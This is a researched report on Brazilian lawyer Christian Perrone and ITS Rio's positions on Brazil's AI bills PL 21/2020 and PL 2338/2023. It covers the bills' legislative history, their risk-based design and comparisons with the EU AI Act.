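# Christian Perrone on Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023 and digital regulation

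## Who Christian Perrone is and the laws he comments on

Christian Perrone is a Brazilian lawyer and public policy consultant who works on technology regulation. He has headed the law and GovTech teams at the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio), a research institute. GovTech is government use of digital technology and the policy work on it. He comments on two AI bills, PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023 (PL is short for *projeto de lei*, or bill), and on Brazil's data protection law, the electoral court's rules on campaign material and the country's cybersecurity policy.

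### Training and posts

Perrone came to technology policy from international law. His entry in Brazil's research database BrCris, under his full name, *Christian Augusto Slomp Perrone de Oliveira*, lists a master's degree in international law from Cambridge, a diploma in human rights law from the European University Institute in Italy, and a doctorate in international law and digital law from the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). It also lists a period as a Fulbright researcher at Georgetown University in the United States.

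He finished that doctorate sometime between May 2020 and December 2022. ITS Rio (2020) listed him as a doctoral student in a faculty list for its postgraduate course in digital law. A later list for the same course, ITS Rio's *Professores convidados* (2022), gives him the title of doctor and describes the focus of his doctorate as international regulation and technology.

Before December 2022 he had also worked for several bodies of the inter-American system, the institutions around the Organization of American States (OAS). He was secretary of the Inter-American Juridical Committee, which advises the OAS on legal questions. According to Datasphere's *Christian Perrone*, he worked closely there with the rapporteur on privacy and data protection, the committee member who follows that subject. He was also a human rights specialist for the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which examines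 complaints against states, and for the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which rules on them. His published profiles give no years for these posts.

Perrone appears to have joined ITS Rio between 2015 and May 2020. ITS Rio (2017) did not include him among the 23 team members named in its annual report on the work of 2015, but he was teaching on the institute's course by May 2020. By December 2022 he was head of its "Direitos" and GovTech areas. "Direitos" appears in English as either "Law" or "Rights" because the Portuguese word *direito* covers both, so the two titles refer to the same job.

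The December 2022 list also includes him as a fellow of the Datasphere Initiative, an international organisation concerned with how societies govern data. His biography on the fellowship page appears below a question, apparently his own: "What if data were people: would data be treated in the same way?" The biography still describes him as a doctoral candidate, so it was probably written before the 2022 list.

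The last dated evidence that Perrone heads the ITS teams and holds the fellowship is from December 2022, so it is unconfirmed whether he holds either position in late 2026. The BrCris entry lists him as the current head of the teams, but it is undated. His doctorate is more certain because two profiles list the same one.

### ITS Rio, its money and its other voices

ITS Rio is a non-profit association that studies the legal, social, cultural and political effects of information technology. Columbia Global Centers' *ITS* describes it as an independent think tank whose research is meant to inform public policy. It also teaches, most visibly through the digital law course it runs with UERJ. Much of the work listed in ITS Rio's *Reports* is about AI and data. It includes a design for a Brazilian AI safety institute, a study of what Brazil could learn from European regulation, a report on AI in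 the Brazilian courts and another on data protection in the public sector.

No single funder may supply more than 20% of the institute's support, and a growing share of its income comes from its courses, according to Koala's *ITS Rio*. This profile, on the website of a sales software company, appears to reproduce the institute's own statement about its funding.

Foundations have published some of their grants to the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS). The Ford Foundation gave $200,000 in June 2013 for work on an open and accessible internet. In September 2015 it added $125,000, partly for work on Brazil's internet civil rights law, the Marco Civil da Internet, and on the data protection bill then under discussion. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, later gave larger sums. Its *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS) 2017 Grant* records $575,000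 over two years, for activities that included blockchain, open data and the accountability of algorithms, and a further $900,000 over three years from 2019. The grant closest to AI law came from the Rockefeller Foundation, whose *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro 2023* records $167,900, from September 2023 to June 2025, for a debate on "technodiversity", on the premise that developments such as AI regulation often disregard local values and cultures.

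If Luminate paid its second grant in equal yearly parts, the institute received $300,000 a year from it and needed an annual income of at least $1.5 million to stay within its 20% limit. That is plausible for an institute of this size, but the grant records alone are not enough to confirm it. They also do not show how much companies contribute, which matters because the institute comments on the regulation of technology companies.

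Perrone is one of several people from ITS Rio who speak in public about AI. Three others come up often:

- Fabro Steibel was executive director in December 2022. BrCris' *Fabro Boaz Steibel* also has him on the council that advises Brazil's data protection authority.
- Ronaldo Lemos, a director, represented the institute at a Senate hearing on PL 2338/2023 on 4 September 2024. The subject was self-regulation and good practice.
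- Carlos Affonso Souza, a co-founder and director, teaches law at UERJ. RioMarket's *Carlos Affonso Souza* adds that he writes a column for the news site UOL and is a partner in a law firm.

Someone else may have taken over the top post since 2022. *Closed-door meetings*, an events page of the Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), lists Celina Bottino as executive director in its entry on an AI discussion held shortly before a G20 meeting in June 2024.

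Many people speak for ITS Rio, so a position the institute has taken in the press or before the Senate may belong to any of them. Lemos's testimony in September 2024 is evidence of his own view, and perhaps of the institute's, but not of Perrone's unless Perrone signed the same text or made the same argument elsewhere.

### Two ways to write an AI law

Much of the Brazilian debate is about whether the law should be principles-based or risk-based. A principles-based law states general aims and values, such as fairness or transparency, with few specific duties or penalties. A risk-based law sets duties according to the harm a use of AI could do, with heavy obligations for dangerous uses and few or none for trivial ones.

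Suppose a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan. Under a law of principles, the bank must not discriminate and should be open about its methods, but the statute does not specify how. An applicant who suspects bias has to argue from the general principle, and a court or banking regulator then decides what the bank should have done. Under a risk-based law, the legislator or a regulator decides in advance which risk category credit scoring belongs to. If the category is a serious one, the bank may have to assess the system's effects and keep records before using it on applicants, while the bank's spam filter would face almost no requirements.

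Principles are short, go out of date slowly, and leave room for the regulators who know a sector best, but they are hard to enforce without penalties. With categories, firms know which rules apply to them and regulators have something definite to check, but a badly drawn list burdens harmless products or misses harmful ones. General-purpose systems are harder to categorize because one customer may use them to write birthday cards and another to screen job applicants.

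The two bills roughly follow this division. Marina Garrote, in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, describes PL 21/2020 as a minimal bill with no specific obligations or sanctions for companies. PL 2338/2023 borrows its graded structure from the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The Brazilian bill permits the use of systems it calls "high-risk", subject to extra duties, and prohibits the use of those it calls "excessive-risk".

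The label "risk-based" still describes only part of the second bill. Garrote points out that the jurists who drafted it also gave people rights that apply to every AI system, whatever its level of risk, in keeping with a Brazilian habit of building regulation around individual and collective rights. She plainly prefers this bill to its predecessor, and she used to work at Data Privacy Brasil, whose founding director, Bruno Bioni, helped draft it. Her verdict on the two bills therefore calls for more caution than her description of how they differ.

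### The law already in force

Brazil already had a general data protection law, Law 13.709 of 2018 (known by its Portuguese initials, LGPD), when both bills were written. It governs how companies and public bodies collect, use and share information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights over their data. Software that judges individuals nearly always uses such information, so the LGPD applies to much AI even though it is not an AI law. It also has a specific rule on automated decisions.

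Consumer law also applies to AI. Garrote recounts a suit that the consumer organisation IDEC brought against ViaQuatro, the private company that runs a subway line in São Paulo. ViaQuatro had collected and processed passengers' biometric data for advertising without their informed consent, and the court ordered it to pay R$500,000. IDEC won under consumer protection legislation, although Brazil had no AI statute. Academics and civil society groups who opposed PL 21/2020 feared that a weak AI law would leave people with less protection than consumer law already gave them.

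The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) heads a separate branch of the judiciary that both organises Brazil's elections and decides disputes about them. It issues binding rules for each election, so it can respond to a new campaign technique without waiting for Congress to pass a statute. One example is deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not.

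Some of the same people advise these institutions. CPDP's *Bruno Bioni*, a speaker biography for a data protection conference, records that Bioni served on both the Senate's commission of jurists and a TSE committee that studied integrity and transparency on internet platforms.

### How the bills moved through Congress

The official log of the later bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), supplies the dates from December 2024 onwards.

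- **29 September 2021:** The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed PL 21/2020.
- **April to December 2022:** A commission of jurists, a group of legal experts whom the Senate had appointed, drafted a replacement for the earlier AI bills.
- **3 May 2023:** Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced PL 2338/2023, which reproduced the commission's proposal.
- **16 August 2023:** The Senate set up a temporary committee to consider the competing AI bills.
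- **5 December 2024:** The committee approved a revised text of PL 2338/2023.
- **10 December 2024:** The full Senate passed it.
- **17 March 2025:** The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies.

Accounts of when the bill was introduced differ by a day. MercoPress' *Bill to regulate AI submitted at Brazil's Senate* (2023) reported that Pacheco submitted it on a Thursday, which would be 4 May.

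The Senate passed a revised version of the bill that Pacheco had introduced. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the committee's rapporteur, presented a revised text on 4 July 2024, but five days later the committee postponed its consideration. After the September hearing at which Lemos spoke, Gomes presented further revisions on 28 November, 3 December and 5 December. By then senators' proposed amendments were numbered up to 198, and Gomes's consolidated text became number 199. Senators proposed another 45 amendments for the floor debate. Senator Esperidião Amin withdrew 14 of his own, and the Senate rejected the other 31. Four senators recorded their opposition.

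Comments on "the AI bill" therefore need a date, because praise or criticism of one version does not automatically apply to the next. A remark from mid-2023 concerns the jurists' draft, while one from the second half of 2024 may concern any of several versions by Gomes.

When the Senate adopted Gomes's text of PL 2338/2023 on 10 December, it archived the seven other proposals it had been considering alongside that bill. The oldest dated from 2019, and one was PL 21/2020, the bill of principles that the Chamber had passed in 2021. The Chamber therefore received a bill with a different design from the one it had passed. Under Article 65 of the Constitution, the Chamber reviews the Senate's text and can approve it, shelve it or amend it, in which case the bill goes back to the Senate.

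## The bill of principles and the 2022 submission to the Senate's jurists

PL 21/2020, the bill of principles, had only ten articles in the version that the Chamber of Deputies passed. CyberBRICS, an academic project on digital policy, published the text in English as *Non-official Translation of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Bill, n. 21/2020*. Article 4 listed fifteen "foundations", among them free enterprise, human rights, self-regulation and national defence. Article 5 added eight principles, including that AI systems should seek results that benefit humanity and respect human dignity. The principles also covered unlawful biases, but the bill only "recommended" that the people who build and run AI systems look for them and reduce them.

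A few provisions were more definite. People would have had a right to know when they were talking to a chatbot and who was responsible for a system. If a system could pose a considerable risk to fundamental rights, they would also have had a right to know the general criteria it used, subject to trade secrecy. Developers and operators would have had to document how they managed their systems. The bill would also have let developers train AI on copyrighted works as long as this did not affect the owner's normal exploitation of them.

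Under Article 6, public authorities could write specific rules for AI "only when absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law, and each sector's regulator would act in its own field. Intervention had to be proportional to the risk, which authorities had to weigh against the system's benefits and the risks of similar systems without AI. The bill of principles also used the language of risk, but it did not sort systems into categories. Where an authority found a high risk, the article empowered it only to request information about safety measures. Sectoral bodies acting under federal regulations would have to impose any further duties later.

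Liability would normally have depended on fault. A job applicant rejected by a defective screening program, for example, would probably have had to prove negligence. Consumers would not have had to prove it, but each company would have owed them compensation only for its own part in the harm.

### The case against the bill and the case for it

Critics objected mainly that the bill listed values without giving anyone the means to enforce them. Data Privacy Brasil, Bioni's organisation, argued in a 2021 technical note that the text relied so heavily on principles that it lacked the coercive force expected of a statute. It wanted to combine principles with specific duties, because principles can guide developers and give citizens something to invoke while regulators learn enough to write the duties. It also proposed a precautionary principle, under which developers would lose discretion as a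 threat to fundamental rights became more serious, and in grave cases could not use the system at all.

Researchers at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and research centre, thought the bill had more legal force. In *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, Salomão, Leme and colleagues concluded that the bill's principles, rights and duties were binding but found no penalty for ignoring them. They contrasted this with Article 71 of the draft EU AI Act, which provided for fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

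Both notes concern the bill's original version, which had sixteen articles, including two on the rights of affected people and one on the duties of AI developers and operators. The version the Chamber passed has no such articles, though some rights and duties appear among its principles. The objection therefore applies at least as strongly to the final text.

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), based in Washington, found in *Brazil's Draft Laws on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that this final text required authorities to act in proportion to risk but gave no criteria for judging it. Such criteria might have included how many people a system affects, how severe the harm could be or how much control a human keeps over it. Without them, two officials could treat the same system differently. The bill also made "agents" liable without defining the word. In *Inteligência artificial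 e regulação*, a presentation to the Senate, Paulo Rená, a researcher at the institute IRIS, added that the bill lacked any method of enforcement or impact analysis.

The Chamber had also considered the bill under an urgent procedure, which Salomão and colleagues thought incompatible with the public debate the subject needed. They pointed out that the European Commission had received 1,215 contributions before publishing its own proposal.

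The deputies nevertheless approved the bill by 413 votes to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's bulletin *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021). The left-wing PSOL was the only party to oppose it, The Rio Times reported. Its leader, Talíria Petrone, acknowledged that the text had improved but wanted more hearings and a longer debate, like the one that had preceded the Marco Civil da Internet.

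Luísa Canziani, the deputy who wrote the version that passed, defended it by arguing that technology keeps changing and the law should not limit it. "We seek to build a principled law that promotes the use of technology," she told the Chamber. The federal government had a similar worry. At a Senate debate on a related bill in July 2021, recorded in Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021), the digital government secretary, Luis Felipe Monteiro, warned against limits that would hold back development and leave Brazil behind in a global race. He approved of putting ethical principles into law but thought the Senate bill needed more discussion.

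Canziani's concern about change was reasonable. ChatGPT appeared fourteen months after the Chamber's vote, and a detailed list of AI uses from 2021 would probably have needed revision almost at once. This concern supports general duties, but general duties can carry penalties, as in the LGPD, which combines broad principles with fines. Canziani's preference still matters because she chairs the Chamber's special committee on PL 2338/2023, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence*, a legal directory's article on the bill.

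### What ITS Rio thought of the bill, and Perrone's part in it

Perrone is not known to have criticised PL 21/2020 in any interview or signed article. He comes closest as a reviewer, with Celina Bottino, of ITS Rio's *Panorama regulatório de Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2022). Matheus Drummond and João Víctor Carneiro wrote this survey of the Brazilian law that already applied to AI. A reviewer need not share every conclusion, so the survey's argument is better evidence of the institute's position than of his.

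Drummond and Carneiro wanted to dispel the idea that Congress was writing on a blank page. They went through the innovation law, the Marco Civil, the LGPD and the national plan for connected devices, then government strategies and the rules that the National Council of Justice had made for AI in the courts. Congress, they concluded, should legislate further only where three conditions held together:

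- existing law does not address the problem;
- there is clear evidence that new wording is necessary;
- the technology has developed far enough for people to understand some of its effects and risks.

They expected few proposals to pass this test. In their view, PL 21/2020 was hasty and had little connection to existing law, and its definitions and liability rules could create more uncertainty than they removed. They also complained that Brazil had held no proper public debate on the basic approach, whereas the European Commission had spent years preparing an approach based on levels of risk. For the time being, they preferred national policies on connectivity, data and infrastructure, and thought legislation might be premature.

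The *Panorama* and Data Privacy Brasil criticised the same bill for different reasons. Data Privacy Brasil wanted a law with more force, while the two ITS Rio writers doubted that Brazil needed a general AI law yet. Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio had also called the regulation rushed, in an article for *MIT Sloan Management Review Brasil*. That criticism is Steibel's own, though Perrone later forwarded a reference to it.

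### The submission of 10 June 2022

The commission of jurists invited outside comments while it worked on its draft. Perrone, who was not a member, emailed it a submission from ITS Rio on 10 June 2022. The Senate published the submission, *Contribuição para tomada de subsídios* (2022), with his covering message. ITS Rio had prepared it with the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society at BI Norwegian Business School and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. The three worked together under the name "3AI".

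Perrone's name and job title appear on the email, but the message closes in the institute's name and no individual author is listed in the document. The document therefore counts as a position he submitted with others, and his share of the drafting is unknown. Much of it is an annotated reading list of thirteen items, grouped under the commission's four themes. The partners make their own arguments in short introductions to each group, often a paragraph or two long.

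By this point the partners had moved from asking whether to have an AI law to asking what it should contain. They did not explain how this fitted with the warning against premature legislation in the *Panorama*, the first item on their reading list. The most likely reason for the change is that the Senate had already decided to draft a law.

### The trouble with one definition

According to the Senado Federal, the jurists had opened a hearing on 28 April 2022 by asking which concept of AI suited the law and whether the statute had to spell it out. ITS Rio and its partners answered that AI is a family of technologies, systems and applications, so a single definition may cover more than the legislator wants, such as simple automation, or miss something important. They liked the approach in the draft EU AI Act, which had a short definition and an annex listing the techniques that counted as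 AI. Legislators could update the annex more easily than the law itself.

The EU later abandoned that solution, and its 2024 AI Act has no annex of AI techniques. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system by what it does, as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission interprets this definition in guidelines, which it can revise without changing the Act.

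The partners' own first objection applied to the draft annex, which included statistical approaches, a phrase broad enough to cover ordinary forecasting software. The final Act is closer to their general preference, a short definition with some way of updating its application, than to the example they chose. The EU also kept an updatable annex for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which the Commission can amend.

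PL 21/2020 had put a very similar list of techniques in the statute itself, and ICNL noted how closely its definition followed the European draft. The bill excluded automation that only follows preset parameters and cannot learn, so it had already dealt with the partners' example of a definition that is too broad. But the exclusion risked making the definition too narrow, since a welfare program with fixed rules could wrongly refuse thousands of people and still fall outside the law.

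### Effects, risks and the life of a system

The partners also said that a law should regulate the effects of technology, and that many existing rules already cover effects like those of AI, so the new law should concentrate on what is unique to AI. The ViaQuatro case, which IDEC won under consumer law, supports the point about existing rules. Identifying which effects are unique is harder. Discrimination in lending is an old problem, but an applicant may find it much harder to prove when the bank cannot explain its model's decisions.

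The partners also wanted duties to increase with risk. They wrote that a chatbot can harm its users, but live facial recognition in public spaces has a different potential for harm, and some uses may affect vulnerable groups more. They thought the European proposal might be the best way to both protect rights and encourage innovation, because its restrictions and safeguards were proportionate to the risk. In some circumstances, the danger could justify banning the development or use of a system.

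This was the clearest departure from PL 21/2020, which had left authorities to assess risk case by case. But ITS Rio and its partners did not propose a list of high-risk uses or say who should draw one up. They also did not mention fines, although the lack of penalties was the main complaint about the earlier bill. Perrone's submission therefore shows that he supported graduated duties in June 2022, but not how strictly he wanted the state to enforce them.

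The partners compared the impacts of AI to those of electricity, which changed homes, cities and industries at once. They asked the jurists to consider a system's whole life, from research and design through development and deployment to continuous monitoring, because a system that learns can change after its release. A hospital might test a diagnostic tool thoroughly and then find that it performs worse as its patients or equipment change. The partners also wanted the law to address the data a system uses, both in training and later, whether or not the data were personal.

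This is in slight tension with their advice to regulate effects, because rules for research and design apply before a system has affected anyone. The two ideas are compatible if the law applies early duties only to systems whose foreseeable uses are dangerous, but the partners did not say this explicitly.

### Inclusion and transparency

The partners wanted Brazil to adapt foreign ideas of harm to its own circumstances. They observed that many countries approach the impacts of AI through non-discrimination and diversity. They considered it important for Brazil to look at socioeconomic progress too, and asked for a specific focus on inclusion in public services. For example, a benefits app may apply the same fair rule to every applicant but still exclude people without smartphones, whom an audit for bias among its users would miss.

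Perrone had worked on this subject before. The reading list includes "IA, Inclusão e Diversidade", a chapter he and Steibel published in 2021 in a book on AI, society, the economy and the state, edited by Rony Vainzof and Andriei Gutierrez. According to the summary in ITS Rio's submission, the chapter maps how AI can discriminate against people or exclude them, discusses what developers and governments must consider to avoid deepening Brazil's long-standing prejudices and inequality, and explores public and private forms of governance. It is the only one of the thirteen items that names Perrone as an author, so inclusion is the part of the submission most securely connected to his own work.

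The partners devoted one sentence to transparency. They thought that transparency duties make most sense in context, and they referred the jurists to two articles by Heike Felzmann and colleagues, who treat transparency as a means of holding institutions to account. For example, a person refused a bank loan needs to know what counted against them and how to contest the decision, and publishing the source code would help them very little. An auditor may need the test results and information about the training data. The partners also wanted rights that let both individuals and groups exercise some control over AI, in keeping with the balance among fundamental rights in Brazilian law.

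PL 21/2020 had a modest version of contextual transparency, because it required disclosure of a system's general criteria only where there was considerable risk. The debate over whether to pass a light law or a stricter one is therefore partly about what companies may withhold. The partners did not discuss the bill's exception for trade secrets, on which much of its transparency rule depended.

### Shared oversight and regulatory sandboxes

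The partners took two models for AI oversight from Brazil's internet governance, the Marco Civil and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which has seats for government, business, civil society and academics. They argued that AI reaches into so many sectors that its governance will tend to need several regulators and several kinds of instrument. They did not say which body should decide when regulators disagree. The Steering Committee is an imperfect model for an AI regulator because it mainly coordinates and recommends, while a regulator would also have to investigate and punish companies.

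In this part of the document, the partners suggested that the jurists build on Article 7 of PL 21/2020, which encouraged regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which a regulator lets firms test a product under adapted rules. They proposed two additions. First, regulators should run sandboxes together, because an AI product often falls under more than one regulator. For example, a tool that sorts hospital patients by urgency concerns both the health regulator and the data protection authority. The partners cited British experience as a model. Second, sandboxes should be able to work across borders, and on this point they recommended a study by the Datasphere Initiative, of which Perrone was a fellow by December 2022. They thought the law could recognise and support such arrangements without regulating them in detail.

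The submission's influence is difficult to trace. The jurists' final report of December 2022 ran to more than 900 pages and drew on earlier bills, foreign law, hearings and written comments, according to Inside Privacy's *Brazil's Senate Committee Publishes AI Report and Draft AI Law*. Many contributors wanted duties that increase with risk, so a resemblance between the submission and the jurists' draft is weak evidence that the submission shaped it.

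Sandboxes moved forward outside Congress. In October 2023 the data protection authority (ANPD) published *Sandbox Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Dados no Brasil* (2023), asking for comments on a pilot. ITS Rio replied jointly with UERJ Reg., a regulation laboratory at UERJ, in *Consulta Pública ANPD Sandbox Regulatório*. ITS Rio has also published *Sandboxes Regulatórios de Inteligência Artificial*, a practical guide by Cristina Alves based on British experience and edited by João Victor Archegas and Celina Bottino. The reply is in the name of the two institutions and the guide is by Alves, so neither is evidence of what Perrone thought about sandboxes after 2022.

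## The risk-based bill PL 2338/2023 and the European model

Perrone's 2022 submission supported duties that increase with risk, and PL 2338/2023 adopted that approach eleven months later. He has no known public comments on the bill, on what the Chamber should change in it, or on Europe's influence over AI law in Latin America. His most closely related known work is a chapter with Pedro Braga, in a collection on the Internet Governance Forum's website, about an AI sandbox at Rio de Janeiro's public defender's office. Because the chapter is a case study of one institution, it is weak evidence of his views on a national law.

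ITS Rio has published several reports on the bill, and Steibel and Lemos have both addressed congressional committees about it. Their views and the institute's are therefore much better documented than Perrone's.

### How the Senate's text works

The Senate's text sets basic rules for every AI system and defines two categories of riskier ones. Article 13 prohibits excessive-risk systems. These include autonomous weapons and software that uses personality traits or past behaviour to predict whether someone will commit a crime, according to BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote*. Article 13 also prohibits live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for policing. Article 14 lists the high-risk uses, such as recruitment, medical diagnosis and border control. Regulators can add to this list under criteria in Article 15.

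The bill places duties on three kinds of "AI agent". The developer builds a system, the distributor supplies it, and the applier (*aplicador*) uses it. A hospital that buys and uses a diagnostic tool is an applier, even if none of its staff can write code.

Companies classify their own systems by risk. Earlier drafts required a preliminary risk assessment of every system before release, but BNamericas reported that the final version made this optional, except for generative and general-purpose systems. A company could therefore decide that its product was low-risk without recording why, and a regulator might learn of a mistake only after someone complained.

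Article 25 requires an algorithmic impact assessment for each high-risk system, a study of how the system could harm people's rights and how to reduce that harm. Companies must do the assessment before the system goes on the market, share the result with the authorities and update it periodically. The developer must publish the conclusions. If an unexpected and serious risk appears later, the companies must also warn the people it affects.

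The Brazilian Report wrote in May 2023 that some experts thought the jurists' draft was already out of date because it predated the ChatGPT boom. The Senate's text has separate rules for generative AI. Developers must look for systemic risks before release, document their tests and any risks they could not reduce, and try to use less energy.

A new national system of regulators, the SIA, would enforce the law. The ANPD would supervise the SIA, whose members would include state bodies, self-regulatory organisations and specialists, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The Central Bank and other sector regulators would continue to oversee their own fields, and the ANPD would cover activities that have no regulator. This partly settles a question ITS Rio and its partners left open in 2022, because the bill gives one body the job of coordinating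 the others. Steibel still saw difficulties, and his August 2025 slides for the Chamber's committee list "sectoral fragmentation", "residual authority" and market concentration among the issues. He also set out the EU's own arrangement of boards, panels and national authorities.

The jurists' draft would have made companies strictly liable for harm from high-risk systems, so victims would not have had to prove fault. The Senate replaced that rule with existing law, applying the consumer code to consumers and the Civil Code to most other people. Judges must consider a system's autonomy and risk when deciding which liability rule applies. They must also shift the burden of proof to the company when the way a system works would make it excessively hard for the victim to prove a case.

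Fines are the clearest difference from PL 21/2020, which had none. The 2023 bill capped them at R$50 million or 2% of a company's revenue, and the Senate kept those caps. The bill also let regulators suspend a company's AI activities. The EU AI Act allows much higher fines for prohibited practices, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### A hiring tool and a rejected applicant

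Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applications and rejects the bottom half without anyone reading them. The software is high-risk because it is used for recruitment. ITS Rio's *Como regular a Inteligência Artificial?* (2024) noted that the 2023 bill already listed recruitment as high-risk. Proposed amendment 140 would have deleted the employment item from Article 14, according to the Senado Federal, but the item stayed in.

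Before selling the tool, the developer must document how it works, test its accuracy and reliability, and take steps against discriminatory bias. The chain has to keep its own records, check the results for discrimination and document how much human supervision the tool has. The impact assessment should bring this information together. It might show that the software ranks women lower because most of the chain's past hires were men. The companies would then have to correct the problem before using the tool.

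An applicant has a right to know that the chain uses AI. If the chain rejects her, she can ask for an explanation, contest the decision and ask for human supervision of it. The chain must tell her how to exercise these rights, free of charge and in accessible language. These rights would apply alongside the LGPD's rule on automated decisions.

If a recruiter looks at her application again and still rejects it, the bill does not entitle her to the job. She could complain to a regulator, probably the ANPD, since no agency supervises recruitment as the Central Bank supervises lending. She could also sue for discrimination and ask the judge to shift the burden of proof. The explanation she receives of her own result might not help her much with such a claim, because it may show that she scored badly for gaps in her employment history but not that the software penalises such gaps more often in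 women. She would need the published conclusions of the impact assessment to find that out, and if these were only two paragraphs long, they would probably lack the detail she needs.

### What senators removed before the vote

The most disputed removal concerned social media. Earlier versions had classified the algorithms that recommend and distribute content on large platforms as high-risk, but the Senate took them off the list, according to Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*. Platforms would therefore not have to carry out the impact assessment for these systems, though the rules for all AI would still apply to them.

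The removal was part of a political bargain. The government and opposition disagreed over passages that required AI systems to respect "information integrity" and combat disinformation. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes cut some of the disputed text so that the committee could approve the bill on 5 December 2024 without a recorded vote.

Workers had lost protections a week earlier, in the version of 28 November. Data Privacy Brasil's *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil* describes that version as a shift towards business during a year of argument over the risk-based model and the new rights. At the request of the National Confederation of Industry, Gomes removed provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. Data Privacy Brasil publicly objected that senators were diluting the bill. In the supermarket example, the chain's staff would have lost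 a formal way to report what they knew about how the software behaved.

The text was still changing shortly before the committee voted. BNamericas counted 49 amendments that Gomes had accepted in full or in part by then, while Covington's *Key votes expected on Brazil's artificial intelligence legal framework* (2024) put the number in the committee's version at 85. The two may have counted differently.

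### ITS Rio counts the obligations

ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2024) counted 56 obligations in the Brazilian bill and 39 in the EU AI Act. Of the 56, 33 applied to developers, distributors and appliers alike. Developers had 38 of the 39 European obligations. The matrix is dated 28 November 2024, the day Gomes published the version of the bill it covers, so it predates the December revisions.

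ITS Rio took its method from a compliance table that Müge Fazlioglu coordinated for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. It listed each obligation, marked who had to meet it, and sorted it by whether it applied to any AI, high-risk AI, generative AI or the public sector. ITS Rio called the work preliminary and exploratory. The document lists no authors and doesn't connect Perrone with the research.

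ITS Rio repeated the exercise several times. In September 2024 it reported 57 Brazilian obligations. The latest known version, *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), covers the text now in the Chamber and lists 68 obligations, compared with 43 in Europe. Of the 68, 34 apply to all three kinds of agent.

These totals depend partly on how the institute counted the duties. Its count for the European law rose from 39 to 43 between November 2024 and June 2025, although the law did not change, so the institute must have divided or selected the duties differently. Some of the Brazilian increase may have the same cause. Article 18 accounts for 13 of the 68 items in the later table, largely because it has parallel lists of documents and tests for developers and appliers, and the institute counted each entry separately.

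The items also differ greatly in importance. The 2024 table includes regulators' criteria for classifying high-risk uses, which are not duties of companies. The 2025 table gives an impact assessment the same value as a public-sector duty to promote the Portuguese language. It also counts respect for privacy, which the LGPD already requires, and the preliminary risk assessment, which was optional for most systems in the version BNamericas described.

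A company's duties would depend on what it does. According to the 2025 table, a private firm that only uses a low-risk system, such as a spam filter, would have eight of the 68 duties. The supermarket chain with its hiring software would have 29. The finding about shared duties also depends partly on the 14 public-sector items, all of which apply to all three kinds of agent. Without them, the shared proportion falls from half to 20 of 54, or 37%.

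ITS Rio is still right that Brazil would put more of the compliance work on companies that buy and use AI, whereas Europe puts most of it on companies that build it. The Brazilian approach makes sense where harm depends on how a customer uses a product. But it is harder on small firms, which may have to document a system they did not design and cannot inspect.

### Too prescriptive or too weak

The software association ABES made a similar complaint before the Senate vote. It called the text "even more prescriptive and restrictive" than the EU's rules, BNamericas reported, and argued that the bill regulated the technology itself instead of its uses. ABES wanted the law to cover only high-risk and excessive-risk systems and general-purpose models. ABES and 13 other associations also warned that a duty to pay for copyrighted training material and disclose datasets could make training AI in Brazil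 unfeasible. More than 600 creators and cultural organisations supported the bill for its copyright rules.

Businesses were divided over the bill. Febraban, the banking federation, considered the final version an adequate compromise between rights and technological development. Banks already have compliance departments and a demanding regulator, so the bill would probably change less for them than for a software start-up.

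The consumer organisation IDEC raised the opposite objection from ABES, saying the final version "drastically reduces" the safeguards. It said people lost rights with each new draft while large technology companies grew more supportive. It particularly objected to dropping the compulsory preliminary assessment, which would have let regulators act before any harm occurred.

Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) rejected the claim that regulation kills innovation and argued that the bill's purpose was to encourage responsible innovation. They also called regulating and developing AI an urgent exercise of sovereignty. Bioni and Laura Schertel Mendes were partly defending their own work, since they had helped write the jurists' draft as members of the commission.

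ITS Rio saw more tension between the two aims. In June 2025, its *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* examined the bill's effect on 37 immediate actions in the government's national AI plan. The study's full title describes the plan and the bill as "strategies in conflict". The study started from the count of 68 obligations, so it shares that count's weaknesses.

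ABES is right that some duties would apply to harmless software. But its proposed solution would also remove the right to know that a system is AI and the general protection against discrimination, which impose little burden in most low-risk cases. The case for exempting small users from documentation is stronger. Neither side measured how much the bill would discourage or encourage innovation, and this cannot be determined by counting clauses.

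### Did Brazil copy Europe?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread to other countries. ITS Rio applied the term to Brazil in *Como regular a Inteligência Artificial?*, which also names no authors. The institute thought the EU's proposal had strongly influenced the jurists. The paper compared three approaches: applying existing law to AI, writing a new AI law, and relying on ethical principles. Brazil had chosen a new law, which can address problems specific to AI but may duplicate rules that banks and other sectors already follow. The institute advised against treating any model as the standard before countries had tested the alternatives.

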